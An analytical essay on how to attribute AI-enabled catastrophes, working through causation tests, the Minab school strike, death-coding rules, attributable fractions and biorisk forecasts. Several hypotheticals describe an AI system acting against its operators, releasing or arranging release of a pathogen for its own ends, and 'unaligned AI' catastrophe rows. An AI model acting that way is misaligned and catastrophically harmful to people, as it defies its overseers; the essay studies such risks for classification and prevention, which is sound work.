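The distinction between a source of risk and a risk factor helps in judging military AI. In their chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to do this soon, because production limits and costs still make them a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction. They are more worried about AI systems in and around nuclear forces, and outline six ways these could make escalation more likely. On that view, military AI is for now mainly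 a risk factor, and nuclear war is the source of the risk.

However, "source" and "factor" describe whole classes of event, and AI's role in a single event can differ from its role in the class. AI in warning systems might slightly raise the yearly chance of nuclear war, which would make it a factor. But if one of those systems then set off a war by mistake, it would be the initiator of that war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Terrorists had attacked another airport, and diverted planes had so crowded the one where the collision happened that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The collision would not have happened without the attack, yet people call it an accident. Explaining why requires a rule for choosing among causes. Officials who record deaths have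 their own rules, but lawyers and philosophers have proposed more general ones.

### Three tests for choosing a cause

The but-for test counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. This rules out irrelevant facts but still admits far too many causes, since the runway collision would not have happened without the terrorists, the crowding or the invention of the aeroplane. The test can also miss causes. If two arsonists separately light fires that merge and destroy a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither fire counts as a cause.

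In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that when courts and ordinary speakers pick one cause from such a list, they tend to trace the event back until they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, somebody drops a lit cigarette in bracken, and as the flames die down a second person pours petrol on them and the forest burns. The second person caused the fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette. A later act does not break the causal chain in this way if the person was mistaken about the facts or acted under compulsion. Somebody who hires a killer is also still responsible for the death, even though the killer acted freely.

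Another approach is to ask which cause someone could best have acted on. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood described a car that overturns on a bend. The driver thinks the cause was taking the corner too fast, the surveyor thinks it was the road surface, and the manufacturer thinks it was the car's design. Each names the cause they could fix, so the answer depends on who is asking. Turchin and Denkenberger hold that accidents usually combine errors at many levels, but that most have one main contributor, which should be the focus of most prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the people who create a risk often have the most leverage over it, but that almost anyone could in principle help.

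### Four hypothetical cases and a real one

The table applies these tests to five cases. In all of them, AI is involved in some way, but a pathogen or an ordinary weapon causes the deaths.

| Case | Would it have happened without AI? | Whose free and informed act came last? | Where could people best have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help | Depends on the terrorist's skill | The terrorist's | The chatbot, the supply of DNA or the terrorist |
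| An AI system releases a pathogen for its own ends | Almost certainly not | The AI system's, if it is an agent | Probably the AI system, before its release |
| A false alarm from an AI warning system starts a nuclear war | Only if other sensors would have made the same mistake | Nobody's | The warning system or the launch procedure |
| Two states fight a nuclear war over an AI race | Unclear | The leaders' | Negotiations, over AI or other disputes |
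| A commander relies on AI targeting and hits a school | Disputed | Nobody's, if the commander was mistaken | Target records and the checks on them |

In the chatbot case, the but-for test depends on what the terrorist could have done without the chatbot. AI is a but-for cause if the chatbot helped a novice who would otherwise have given up, but not if it only saved a trained virologist a few afternoons of reading. AI could therefore be a but-for cause of only one of two attacks that used the same pathogen and killed the same number of people.

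Hart and Honoré's rule gives a clearer answer. The terrorist acted freely and knew what would happen, so the chatbot and the company behind it are background conditions rather than causes. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, similarly defines misuse as a catastrophe in which human decisions are the main cause, and Chin gives "humans" as the entity behind AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Both still include such attacks in surveys of risks from AI because they want to know what AI makes possible, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the terrorist is to blame.

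An AI system that releases a pathogen for its own ends easily passes the but-for test, unless somebody else was about to release something similar. The third test also supports calling this an AI catastrophe, at least from the point of view of the system's developers, who might have trained it differently or kept it offline. The laboratory that unwittingly made the pathogen could reasonably answer differently. How Hart and Honoré's rule applies depends on whether the system counts as an agent.

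In the false-alarm case, AI is a but-for cause only if older equipment or a human analyst would not have made the same error. A leader who launches missiles in response acts deliberately but on a mistaken belief, so the launch does not break the chain of causation, and we can trace the cause back to the false alarm and to whoever relied on an unreliable system. The case for calling AI the cause is therefore stronger for this war than for the terrorist's pandemic, even though the warning system has no goals. The third test doesn't single out AI, because a second, independent sensor or more time to decide might have been enough to prevent the war.

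Martin's story of a "60-Second War" shows how hard a war over AI is to classify. The United States and China are at odds over Taiwan and the development of artificial general intelligence. They build bioweapons, drone swarms and advanced nuclear weapons, and a catastrophic war follows when China invades Taiwan. If the dispute over Taiwan would have led to war anyway, the AI race was not a but-for cause of the war. It might still have been a but-for cause of the death toll, if the war would have been much less destructive without weapons that AI helped develop. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, leaders who knowingly choose such a war are its cause, and the AI race is no more the cause than oil is the cause of a war over an oilfield. A diplomat might still say the race was the cause, if slowing it was easier than settling the status of Taiwan.

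### The Minab school strike

The real case is a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an official told reporters (Michigan Public, 2026). The strike was far too small to count as a global catastrophe, but it is useful for trying out the tests because people have argued for months about AI's part in it.

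The US military was using Maven, a system made by Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the units best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to carry out the attacks. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In September, Bloomberg also described an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan 2026), an article in an openly partisan newsletter, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

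Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, though he accepted that AI helped with targeting. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry at that point, which left AI's role unresolved, as EconoTimes noted.

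The but-for test has a different result under each of these accounts. The strike might well have happened without Maven if the compound was already on the list with an out-of-date record, but not if the military relied on Maven in place of slower human analysis that would have caught the error. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. This suggests that a careful reader could have prevented the strike, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have read the note without Maven.

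Figures on Maven's accuracy do not settle the matter either, because they measure how well it recognises objects, while the dispute over Minab is about how a building the military already knew of stayed on a list of targets. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts.

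Petraeus's point about the final decision matters less than it might seem. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, an order to strike breaks the causal chain only if the person who gave it knew what the target was. Someone who approved an attack on a supposed military site made a mistake, and the causes of that mistake, possibly including trust in Maven, remain causes of the deaths. The chain would break if someone had known that the building was a school and gone ahead, but the leaked findings describe errors. Because those errors leave the deaths with several causes, the findings support neither Semafor's headline, which blames humans instead of AI, nor Erfan's, which says that the Pentagon blames AI.

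The military's response gives some evidence about the third test. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes one possible check, an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. So the people best placed to prevent another such strike decided to fix the records and the checks, and saw AI as part of the solution. They may be right, but a military that values AI also has a reason to prefer remedies that let it keep using AI.

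### Treating an AI system as an agent

Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, so applying their rule to an AI system that releases a pathogen for its own ends requires deciding whether the system is a tool or an agent. If it is a tool, the search for a cause continues past it to the people who built it. They did not intend the deaths, so there is no free and informed act to stop at, only a dangerous product and perhaps some negligence. If the system is an agent, its release of the pathogen is the last deliberate act, and the search stops there. The catastrophe is an AI catastrophe in both cases, but the developers are among its causes in the first and may not be in the second.

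Turchin and Denkenberger would regard an AI system as an autonomous agent once it has a model of itself and final goals of its own. Before that, they treat faults in how it pursues goals as human error. But even if a system acted rationally on goals that conflicted with human ones, they would blame safety researchers or the developer's failure to do safety research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also include both humans and AI when they classify a scenario in which an AI system kills everyone. They attribute its origin to people who did not foresee the harm and its endgame to a deliberate non-human actor.

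There is a good reason to count the developers among the causes of an AI catastrophe. People treat a free human choice as the start of a new chain of causes partly because nobody else gave the person their aims, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training, even if they are not the aims its developers wanted. Someone could reply that humans get their aims from genes and upbringing in much the same way. But the law also holds people responsible for harm they were supposed to guard against, as when a caretaker leaves a building unlocked and thieves get in, and developers arguably have a duty of that kind.

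An AI system's agency also makes it harder to identify the cause in cases of misuse. In Smith's scenario, a terrorist tells an AI system to design a hundred viruses and release them, so the system acts last. If any act by an agent broke the causal chain, the terrorist would not be the cause, which is absurd. The rule about hired killers avoids this result, but it fits less well the more the system decides for itself. If the terrorist wanted to attack one city and the system chose to kill a whole country, both could reasonably be called the cause.

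### Reasons for counting by weapon

None of the three tests gives a general reason to classify a catastrophe by its weapon. A pathogen or a warhead usually passes the but-for test, but the initiator usually does too. Hart and Honoré's rule never selects a weapon, because a weapon cannot act. The third test selects the weapon only when guarding it is the best way to prevent the harm, which is the chokepoint premise. Anyone who uses this test to defend the counting premise therefore has to establish the chokepoint premise first, and even then has a reason to count by weapon only in the cases where the chokepoint premise holds.

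A better defence of classifying catastrophes by weapon is that the weapon is easier to identify than the initiator. It was clear very early that a missile had hit the school in Minab, but AI's role was still unresolved nearly eight months later. Someone who has to record disasters soon after they happen could sensibly classify them by weapon and leave the initiator for later. This reason is weaker for a risk table, because its entries describe events that have not happened. A forecaster can specify that an AI system started an imagined pandemic, although anyone who later checked the forecast against a real pandemic would face the same difficulty as the investigators at Minab.

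## How death statistics assign a death that has several causes

Some methods used in death statistics assign each death to a single cause by rule. Others estimate how many deaths would not have happened without a given cause, so the same death can count towards several causes. The choice of method would greatly change how many deaths from a pandemic that AI helped to start were attributed to AI.

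### The underlying cause

Most countries classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of codes that the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables of death statistics should count each death under its underlying cause. This is the disease that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death" or, if an injury killed the person, the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the injury.

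The rule is meant to help prevent deaths. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), public health measures prevent deaths by breaking the chain of events that leads to them, so the tables need to show where the chains begin. A coder finds the beginning from the death certificate, where the doctor has written the final condition on the top line, whatever led to it on the lines below, and other contributing conditions in a separate part of the form. The coder normally chooses the lowest condition in the chain, as long as it could have caused everything above it.

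When a person with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the death officially counts as an HIV death, because WHO accepts that HIV can cause tuberculosis. HIV weakens the immune system, and people who have it are 12 to 16 times as likely to develop tuberculosis, according to WHO's *Background and burden of HIV-associated TB*. The tuberculosis bacterium does the fatal damage, so HIV is the initiator and tuberculosis is the instrument. The counting premise, which puts a risk under the instrument it works through, would put the death under tuberculosis instead.

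WHO counts the deaths of people who had both tuberculosis and HIV under tuberculosis or under HIV, depending on which disease it is reporting on. Its total of 1.23 million tuberculosis deaths in 2024 includes 150,000 people with HIV. In its HIV statistics, WHO treats such deaths as AIDS-related, and tuberculosis accounted for 167,000 AIDS-related deaths in 2022, or 27% of the total. Both counts are useful because tuberculosis programmes and HIV programmes could each have prevented these deaths, but adding the two totals would count these people twice.

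The rule has exceptions. WHO tells coders not to accept smallpox, plague, anthrax, Ebola or influenza as due to any other cause, even HIV, so a person with HIV who dies of influenza counts as an influenza death. WHO says such instructions are meant to produce the most useful statistics, and warns that some may look wrong from a purely medical point of view. States have tried to turn several of these diseases into weapons. A coder who took the instruction literally would record a death from deliberately released smallpox under smallpox, whoever released it.

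The rule also limits how far back the chain goes. HIV can be an underlying cause, but the shared needle that transmitted it cannot, and neither can the poverty or addiction that led to the needle. By analogy, a chatbot that advised a terrorist months before an attack would be outside the chain, while an AI system that itself released the pathogen would be at the start of it. So even without its exceptions, the underlying-cause rule would count only some AI-enabled pandemics under AI.

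### Shootings and terrorism

When somebody dies of a gunshot, the underlying cause is the event that led to the wound, and the coder adds the wound as a further detail. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Classification of Death and Injury Resulting from Terrorism* explains that the code for such an event combines a mechanism, such as a firearm or a car crash, with a manner. The manner can be accident, suicide, homicide, an act of war or police action, or unknown.

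In ICD-10, the previous edition of the International Classification of Diseases, codes X85 to Y09 cover assault, and most of them specify a weapon or method. Murders with handguns and murders with knives are therefore listed in the same range, while suicides with handguns are listed in another. Researchers who want a total for all gun deaths have to add up codes from several parts of the list, which they can do because the codes for gun deaths specify the weapon.

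Because the ICD had no code for terrorism in 2001, several New York hospitals used at least 15 different codes for the injuries of victims of the 11 September attacks. CDC responded with new American codes, which divide terrorism by means. *Deaths from Terrorism in the United States* lists these codes, including separate ones for destroying aircraft, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Killings under these codes still count towards the homicide total, to keep it comparable with the totals of countries that don't record terrorism separately.

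A risk table could treat AI the same way, with an entry for engineered pandemics and, inside it, a smaller entry for those that an AI system starts. The figure for pandemics would stay comparable with other people's figures, and readers could still see how much of it involved AI. People often identify a weapon long before they agree on who or what was responsible, and the American codes allow for this. Coders can use the terrorism codes only after the federal government has called an event terrorism, so they may first code a death as an assault. If the government later calls the event terrorism, they can change the code.

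Injury codes would fit some AI catastrophes badly, however. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the code would record the manner as homicide and the mechanism as a biological weapon, but it would not record the use of AI, just as the code for a shooting does not record who sold the gun. If an AI system released a pathogen for its own ends, the mechanism would be clear, but the manner would not. The categories are meant for harm that a person intended or that nobody intended, and a release intended by an AI system might be neither.

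### Recording more than one cause

Statisticians lose information when they keep only the underlying cause, so some countries also publish multiple-cause data, which include every condition on the death certificate. In these data, a person with HIV who dies of tuberculosis is counted under both diseases. The figures for all conditions therefore add up to more than the number of deaths, which is not a problem as long as nobody treats the sum as a death toll.

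Statistics based on death certificates include a condition only if somebody wrote it down. South Africa's statistics agency counted around 20,000 tuberculosis deaths from certificates for 2022, while WHO used a model that combines several sources to estimate 54,000 for 2024. allAfrica's *54,000 TB Deaths in South Africa in 2024, According to WHO* attributes the gap mainly to doctors leaving HIV and tuberculosis off the certificates. A laboratory test can detect HIV, but finding out whether a chatbot helped a dead terrorist might require records that only an AI company holds, or that no longer exist.

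The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the University of Washington, separates causes from risk factors. Its researchers assign each death to exactly one cause, then separately estimate how many of those deaths would have been avoided with less exposure to risk factors such as smoking, high blood pressure and polluted air. A death from lung cancer can therefore count towards the totals for both lung cancer and smoking. HIV can be either a cause or a risk factor. The ICD lists it as a cause of death, but WHO also describes it as a risk factor for tuberculosis, alongside undernutrition, diabetes, smoking and alcohol, as in the release that EATG's *WHO Global TB Report 2025* reproduces.

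Under this system, pandemic deaths would be counted under the disease, and AI would be listed in a separate table of risk factors. This is close to following the counting premise, except that AI's contribution would still have its own number. That number might be large, because a risk factor can be a major cause. Smoking, for example, accounts for most lung cancer in many countries.

### Attributable fractions

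The number that epidemiologists give to a risk factor is usually its attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. Suppose that a disease has the rate *R*₁ among people exposed to some factor, and that the same people would have had the rate *R*₀ without the exposure. The attributable fraction among them is

*AF* = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁.

The ratio *R*₁/*R*₀ is the relative risk, *RR*, so the formula can also be written as (*RR* − 1)/*RR*. A factor that doubles the risk accounts for half of the cases among exposed people, and one that multiplies it by five accounts for four fifths.

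Usually only part of a population has been exposed. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, gives the formula for the whole population, where *p* is the proportion of cases who had been exposed:

*PAF* = *p* × (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

If a factor triples the risk and 30% of the people with the disease had been exposed to it, the result is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%. (Krieger prints 80% for this example, which is a slip.)

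The formula applies the but-for test to a whole population, and it has a similar limitation. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites a distinction that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew between excess cases and etiologic cases. Excess cases are those that a factor adds to the total. Etiologic cases are all those in which the factor played a part, including some that would have happened anyway. Attributable fractions normally measure only excess cases. An attack by a virologist who used the chatbot's help but did not need it would be an etiologic case for AI but not an excess one.

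### Why the fractions can exceed 100%

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give made-up rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among the people who do both, giving up smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Giving up drinking would cut it from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions add to 142%.

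The fractions of cases attributed to smoking and to drinking add up to more than 1 because both include the same 6 cases. Of the 12 cases, 1 would have happened anyway, smoking alone adds 3 and drinking alone adds 2. The other 6 happen only when people do both, so stopping either habit would prevent them.

Rothman's component-cause model explains why this is normal. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable, none of which could be left out. Each condition is a component cause. A lamp lights up only if it has a working bulb, sound wiring, a switch that is on and power. People usually say that the switch turned on the light because it changed last, but the light would have stayed off if any of the others had been missing. *The causal pie model* describes a similar lamp with five necessary parts as having "500% causality", because each part is fully responsible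 for the light.

People with the inherited condition phenylketonuria, for example, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein, and its build-up can cause intellectual disability. Doctors prevent the disability by putting affected babies on a special diet. The disability requires both the faulty gene and an ordinary diet, so each accounts for 100% of cases, and it makes no sense to ask how much of the disability is genetic.

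The causes people notice depend on what varies around them. Rothman and Greenland describe a type of chicken that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that diet causes the trait. People who study AI-enabled pandemics could disagree in the same way. Someone who compares AI models and takes the DNA supply for granted will attribute the danger to AI. Someone who compares laboratories and DNA suppliers in a world where everybody has the same AI will think of the danger as biological.

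A common mistake is to calculate one cause's share by subtracting the others from 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to workplace exposure. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this reply assumes each cancer has only one cause. The 40% estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtracting the other causes.

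The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto had the same problem with their famous 1981 table of the causes of cancer. They knew that causes could overlap, so the percentages should not add up neatly to 100%. But their best estimates happened to total 97%, and Krieger found that people have read them as shares of a whole ever since. Peto's revised version in 1985 added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

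A pathogen would cause 100% of the deaths in an AI-enabled pandemic, but AI's share could still be anything up to 100%. Anyone who argues that the pathogen's share leaves nothing for AI is subtracting in the same way.

### Making the shares add up

Sometimes people need shares that add up to a fixed total, for example to divide a bill. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008) proposes dividing the total by taking the causes in order and crediting each one only with the cases not already attributed to earlier causes.

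In the example of people who smoke and drink, removing smoking first prevents 9 of the 12 cases, so smoking gets 75%. Removing alcohol then prevents 2 more, so alcohol gets 17%. The remaining case (8%) would have happened anyway. If alcohol is removed first, alcohol gets 67% and smoking gets 25%. The total is the same, but smoking's share falls by two thirds only because the order changed. Taking the causes in order is reasonable if the order means something, such as the sequence in which a government plans to tackle them, but otherwise it gives a larger share to whichever cause the analyst put first.

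The averaged fraction avoids this by taking the mean of each cause's share over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, so people often call the results Shapley values. Smoking's averaged share is 50% and alcohol's is about 42%.

Averaging treats all the causes alike, but its results depend on how finely the analyst divides them. If a pandemic needed both an AI system and a pathogen, each would get half. If the analyst also listed the paid helper who released the pathogen, each would get a third, and listing the equipment used to spread it would reduce AI's share to a quarter. AI's role would be the same in each case. An attributable fraction avoids this problem, because AI's fraction would be 100% however many other causes were listed.

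### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

These methods can be applied to a forecast. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about biological risks from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the study's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

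The relative risk is 5, so AI's attributable fraction is (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80%. A pathogen causes all of these epidemics, so the pathogen's attributable fraction is 100%. The other methods divide the same 1.5% differently.

| Method | AI's share | Pathogens' share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable fractions | 80% | 100% | 180% |
| In order, AI first | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| In order, pathogens first | 0% | 100% | 100% |
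| Averaged over both orders | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The counting premise, like taking pathogens first, puts the whole 1.5% under pathogens. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell that it was 0.3% before AI improved.

The institute also asked what would happen if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. The median risk was 1.25% in that case, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the same formula, AI's new ability accounts for 76% of the 1.25%, and the lack of those protections accounts for 68%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because most of the added epidemics would need both the AI and the lack of protection.

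The 80% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the 0.3% is the experts' forecast for 2028 as they expected it to be, which already includes whatever help AI gives and some chance that AI would reach the new level in time. If the risk without any AI were 0.2%, AI's fraction would be 87%. The 80% could be too high because a conditional forecast can reflect more than the effect of the condition. A world in which AI matched virologists by early 2026 might also have better automated laboratories, and the experts may have allowed for that.

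Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later forecasts suggest that this did not raise the risk to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 experts and forecasters taken some months after o3 reached that level. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, including outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Most of them were not among the earlier participants, which could explain part of the gap. But experts who say that a test result would raise their estimate fivefold may also think differently once a model has passed the test and nothing terrible has followed.

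### The trial with 153 novices

Parry and colleagues' survey also asked people to predict the results of a trial that measured how AI affects beginners' performance in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with LLMs blocked, and 77 to use leading LLMs as well, with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone, without instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

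The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that does not cause disease. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey had expected 27% with LLMs and 12% without. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% with LLMs and 30% without.

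More people grew cells successfully with LLMs (69% compared with 55%), although this difference too fell just short of statistical significance, and those with LLMs got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

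A multiple of 1.4 corresponds to an attributable fraction of about 30%. At the top of the range the fraction would be 62%, and at the bottom it would be negative, which would mean that LLMs prevented more successes than they added. The whole range is below the forecast's 80%, but the trial tested beginners on laboratory tasks, while the forecast covered epidemics, which could also come from experts, teams or accidents. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in which LLMs made success five times as likely, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, which attributes 57% of the risk to AI. The respondents evidently thought that laboratory skill was one obstacle among several.

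After hearing the real results, 26 of the 65 participants in a second survey lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible response to evidence about the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old, and the small effect found then is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

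### Applying the methods to events that have not happened

When epidemiologists attribute lung cancers to smoking, they compare death rates among very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. No such comparison is possible for AI-enabled epidemics on the scale of the forecasts, because none has happened. Both rates in the formula are therefore guesses, which makes the result less precise than it looks. People's guesses also differ enormously. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the estimates were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. If the raised risk is 1.5%, the formula attributes 33% of it to AI when the starting estimate is 1%, and more than 99% when the starting estimate is 0.005%.

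Even if such epidemics did happen, it might be hard to find a comparison group that didn't use AI. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead people to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, once nearly every laboratory, company and terrorist group uses AI, its use won't distinguish those that cause outbreaks from those that don't, so AI will seem to explain very little. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by denying half of their participants access to LLMs, but nobody could do the same with terrorists.

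The coding rules can be applied without rates, but they are conventions. WHO asks countries not to correct instructions that seem mistaken, because everyone's figures have to be comparable, and another shared rule might have served that purpose equally well. WHO's rule for HIV and tuberculosis therefore shows that deaths can be counted under the cause that started the sequence, but not that a pandemic started by an AI system should be counted under AI. The argument for copying the rule would have to be that it helps with prevention. Health officials can test that for a disease by treating HIV and seeing whether fewer people die of tuberculosis. For AI, officials would need to know whether it is easier to stop the system or the pathogen.

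## How published risk tables and forecasting tournaments classify AI-enabled pandemics and wars

People who estimate the chance of a global catastrophe have no shared classification rules like those that let countries compare their death statistics. Each group words its own questions, and a few words can determine whether an AI-enabled pandemic counts under AI, biology, both or neither.

Three cases show how the sources differ. In the AI-made pandemic, an AI system acting against its operators' wishes designs a virus and gets someone to release it. In the AI-triggered war, a government launches its nuclear weapons after a false alarm from an AI warning system. This section assumes that both events kill enough people to meet each source's threshold. In the third case, a terrorist makes a virus with a chatbot's help. Some sources that would count the AI-made pandemic under AI would count the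 terrorist's attack only under biology.

### Superintelligent AI and unaligned AI

One of the older risk tables is in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). They informally surveyed participants at a conference in Oxford on how likely various dangers were to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The row for AI covered only "superintelligent AI", with median answers of 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. The medians were 10% and 2% for the single biggest engineered pandemic, and 10% and 1% for all nuclear wars together.

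A virus released by a superintelligence would fit both the AI row and the pandemic row, and the wording gives neither row priority. The AI-triggered war belongs under nuclear war, since a warning system that misreads its sensors would not count as superintelligent. For the same reason, the terrorist's attack would be an engineered pandemic, unless the chatbot were far better than anything that existed in 2008. The figures for AI killing a billion people and for AI killing everyone are equal, so respondents seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to do the first would probably go on to do the second. They did not think this about pandemics or nuclear wars, which suggests they had a hostile agent in mind, whatever weapon it used.

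Ord's 2020 table of existential catastrophes assigns 1 in 10 to "unaligned AI". "Unaligned" describes the system's goals, whatever weapons it uses, so the AI-made pandemic fits this row if it leads to an existential catastrophe. It also fits "engineered pandemics", and the row headings do not indicate where to count it. The warning system has a fault but no goals that conflict with human ones, so the war it starts belongs under nuclear war.

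A chatbot that does exactly what a terrorist asks is not unaligned in the usual sense, so on a natural reading, Ord's table counts the terrorist's attack under engineered pandemics and leaves it out of the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. That figure covers only the risk from AI with the wrong goals, though people often quote it as Ord's estimate of the risk from AI. Ord discussed how the main risks had changed since the book in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but did not publish a new table with clearer boundaries.

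### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used more precise wording. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts to estimate various risks, debate them in teams and revise their answers. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes the results on AI.

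The superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 put AI below nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe, but above them as a cause of extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |

The tournament's AI experts were much more worried about AI, at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

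The nuclear question counted deaths only if nuclear weapons were their "direct or proximate cause". The organisers considered nuclear weapons a proximate cause if the catastrophe would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the year before it. Deaths in a nuclear winter would count, and a panel of experts would settle disputes.

Under this rule, the AI-triggered war is a nuclear catastrophe, because the rule applies regardless of who or what started it. The same test for AI would usually also count the war as an AI catastrophe, along with the AI-made pandemic. But the one-year limit could exclude a virus that an AI system designed if a terrorist stored it for eighteen months before releasing it.

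The extinction question was whether AI would "cause human extinction" or reduce the population below 5,000. Participants who thought this could happen named bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on the supply chain, nanobots and other new technology as possible means. They therefore treated an AI system's use of existing weapons as a reason to raise the figure for AI, but under the counting premise it would be a reason to lower that figure.

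The organisers asked about catastrophic pandemics in separate surveys, without written reasons, because they worried that open discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. The general question about engineered pathogens would include a pandemic made by AI. The more detailed questions divided outbreaks by who was responsible, covering attacks by states, attacks by non-state actors and escapes from laboratories. Williams, who wrote with the institute about the biological results, points out that a pathogen released deliberately by an AI system might fit none of these categories, because the tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation. Williams suggests this as one possible reason why experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for pandemics in general but similar figures for most of the specific routes.

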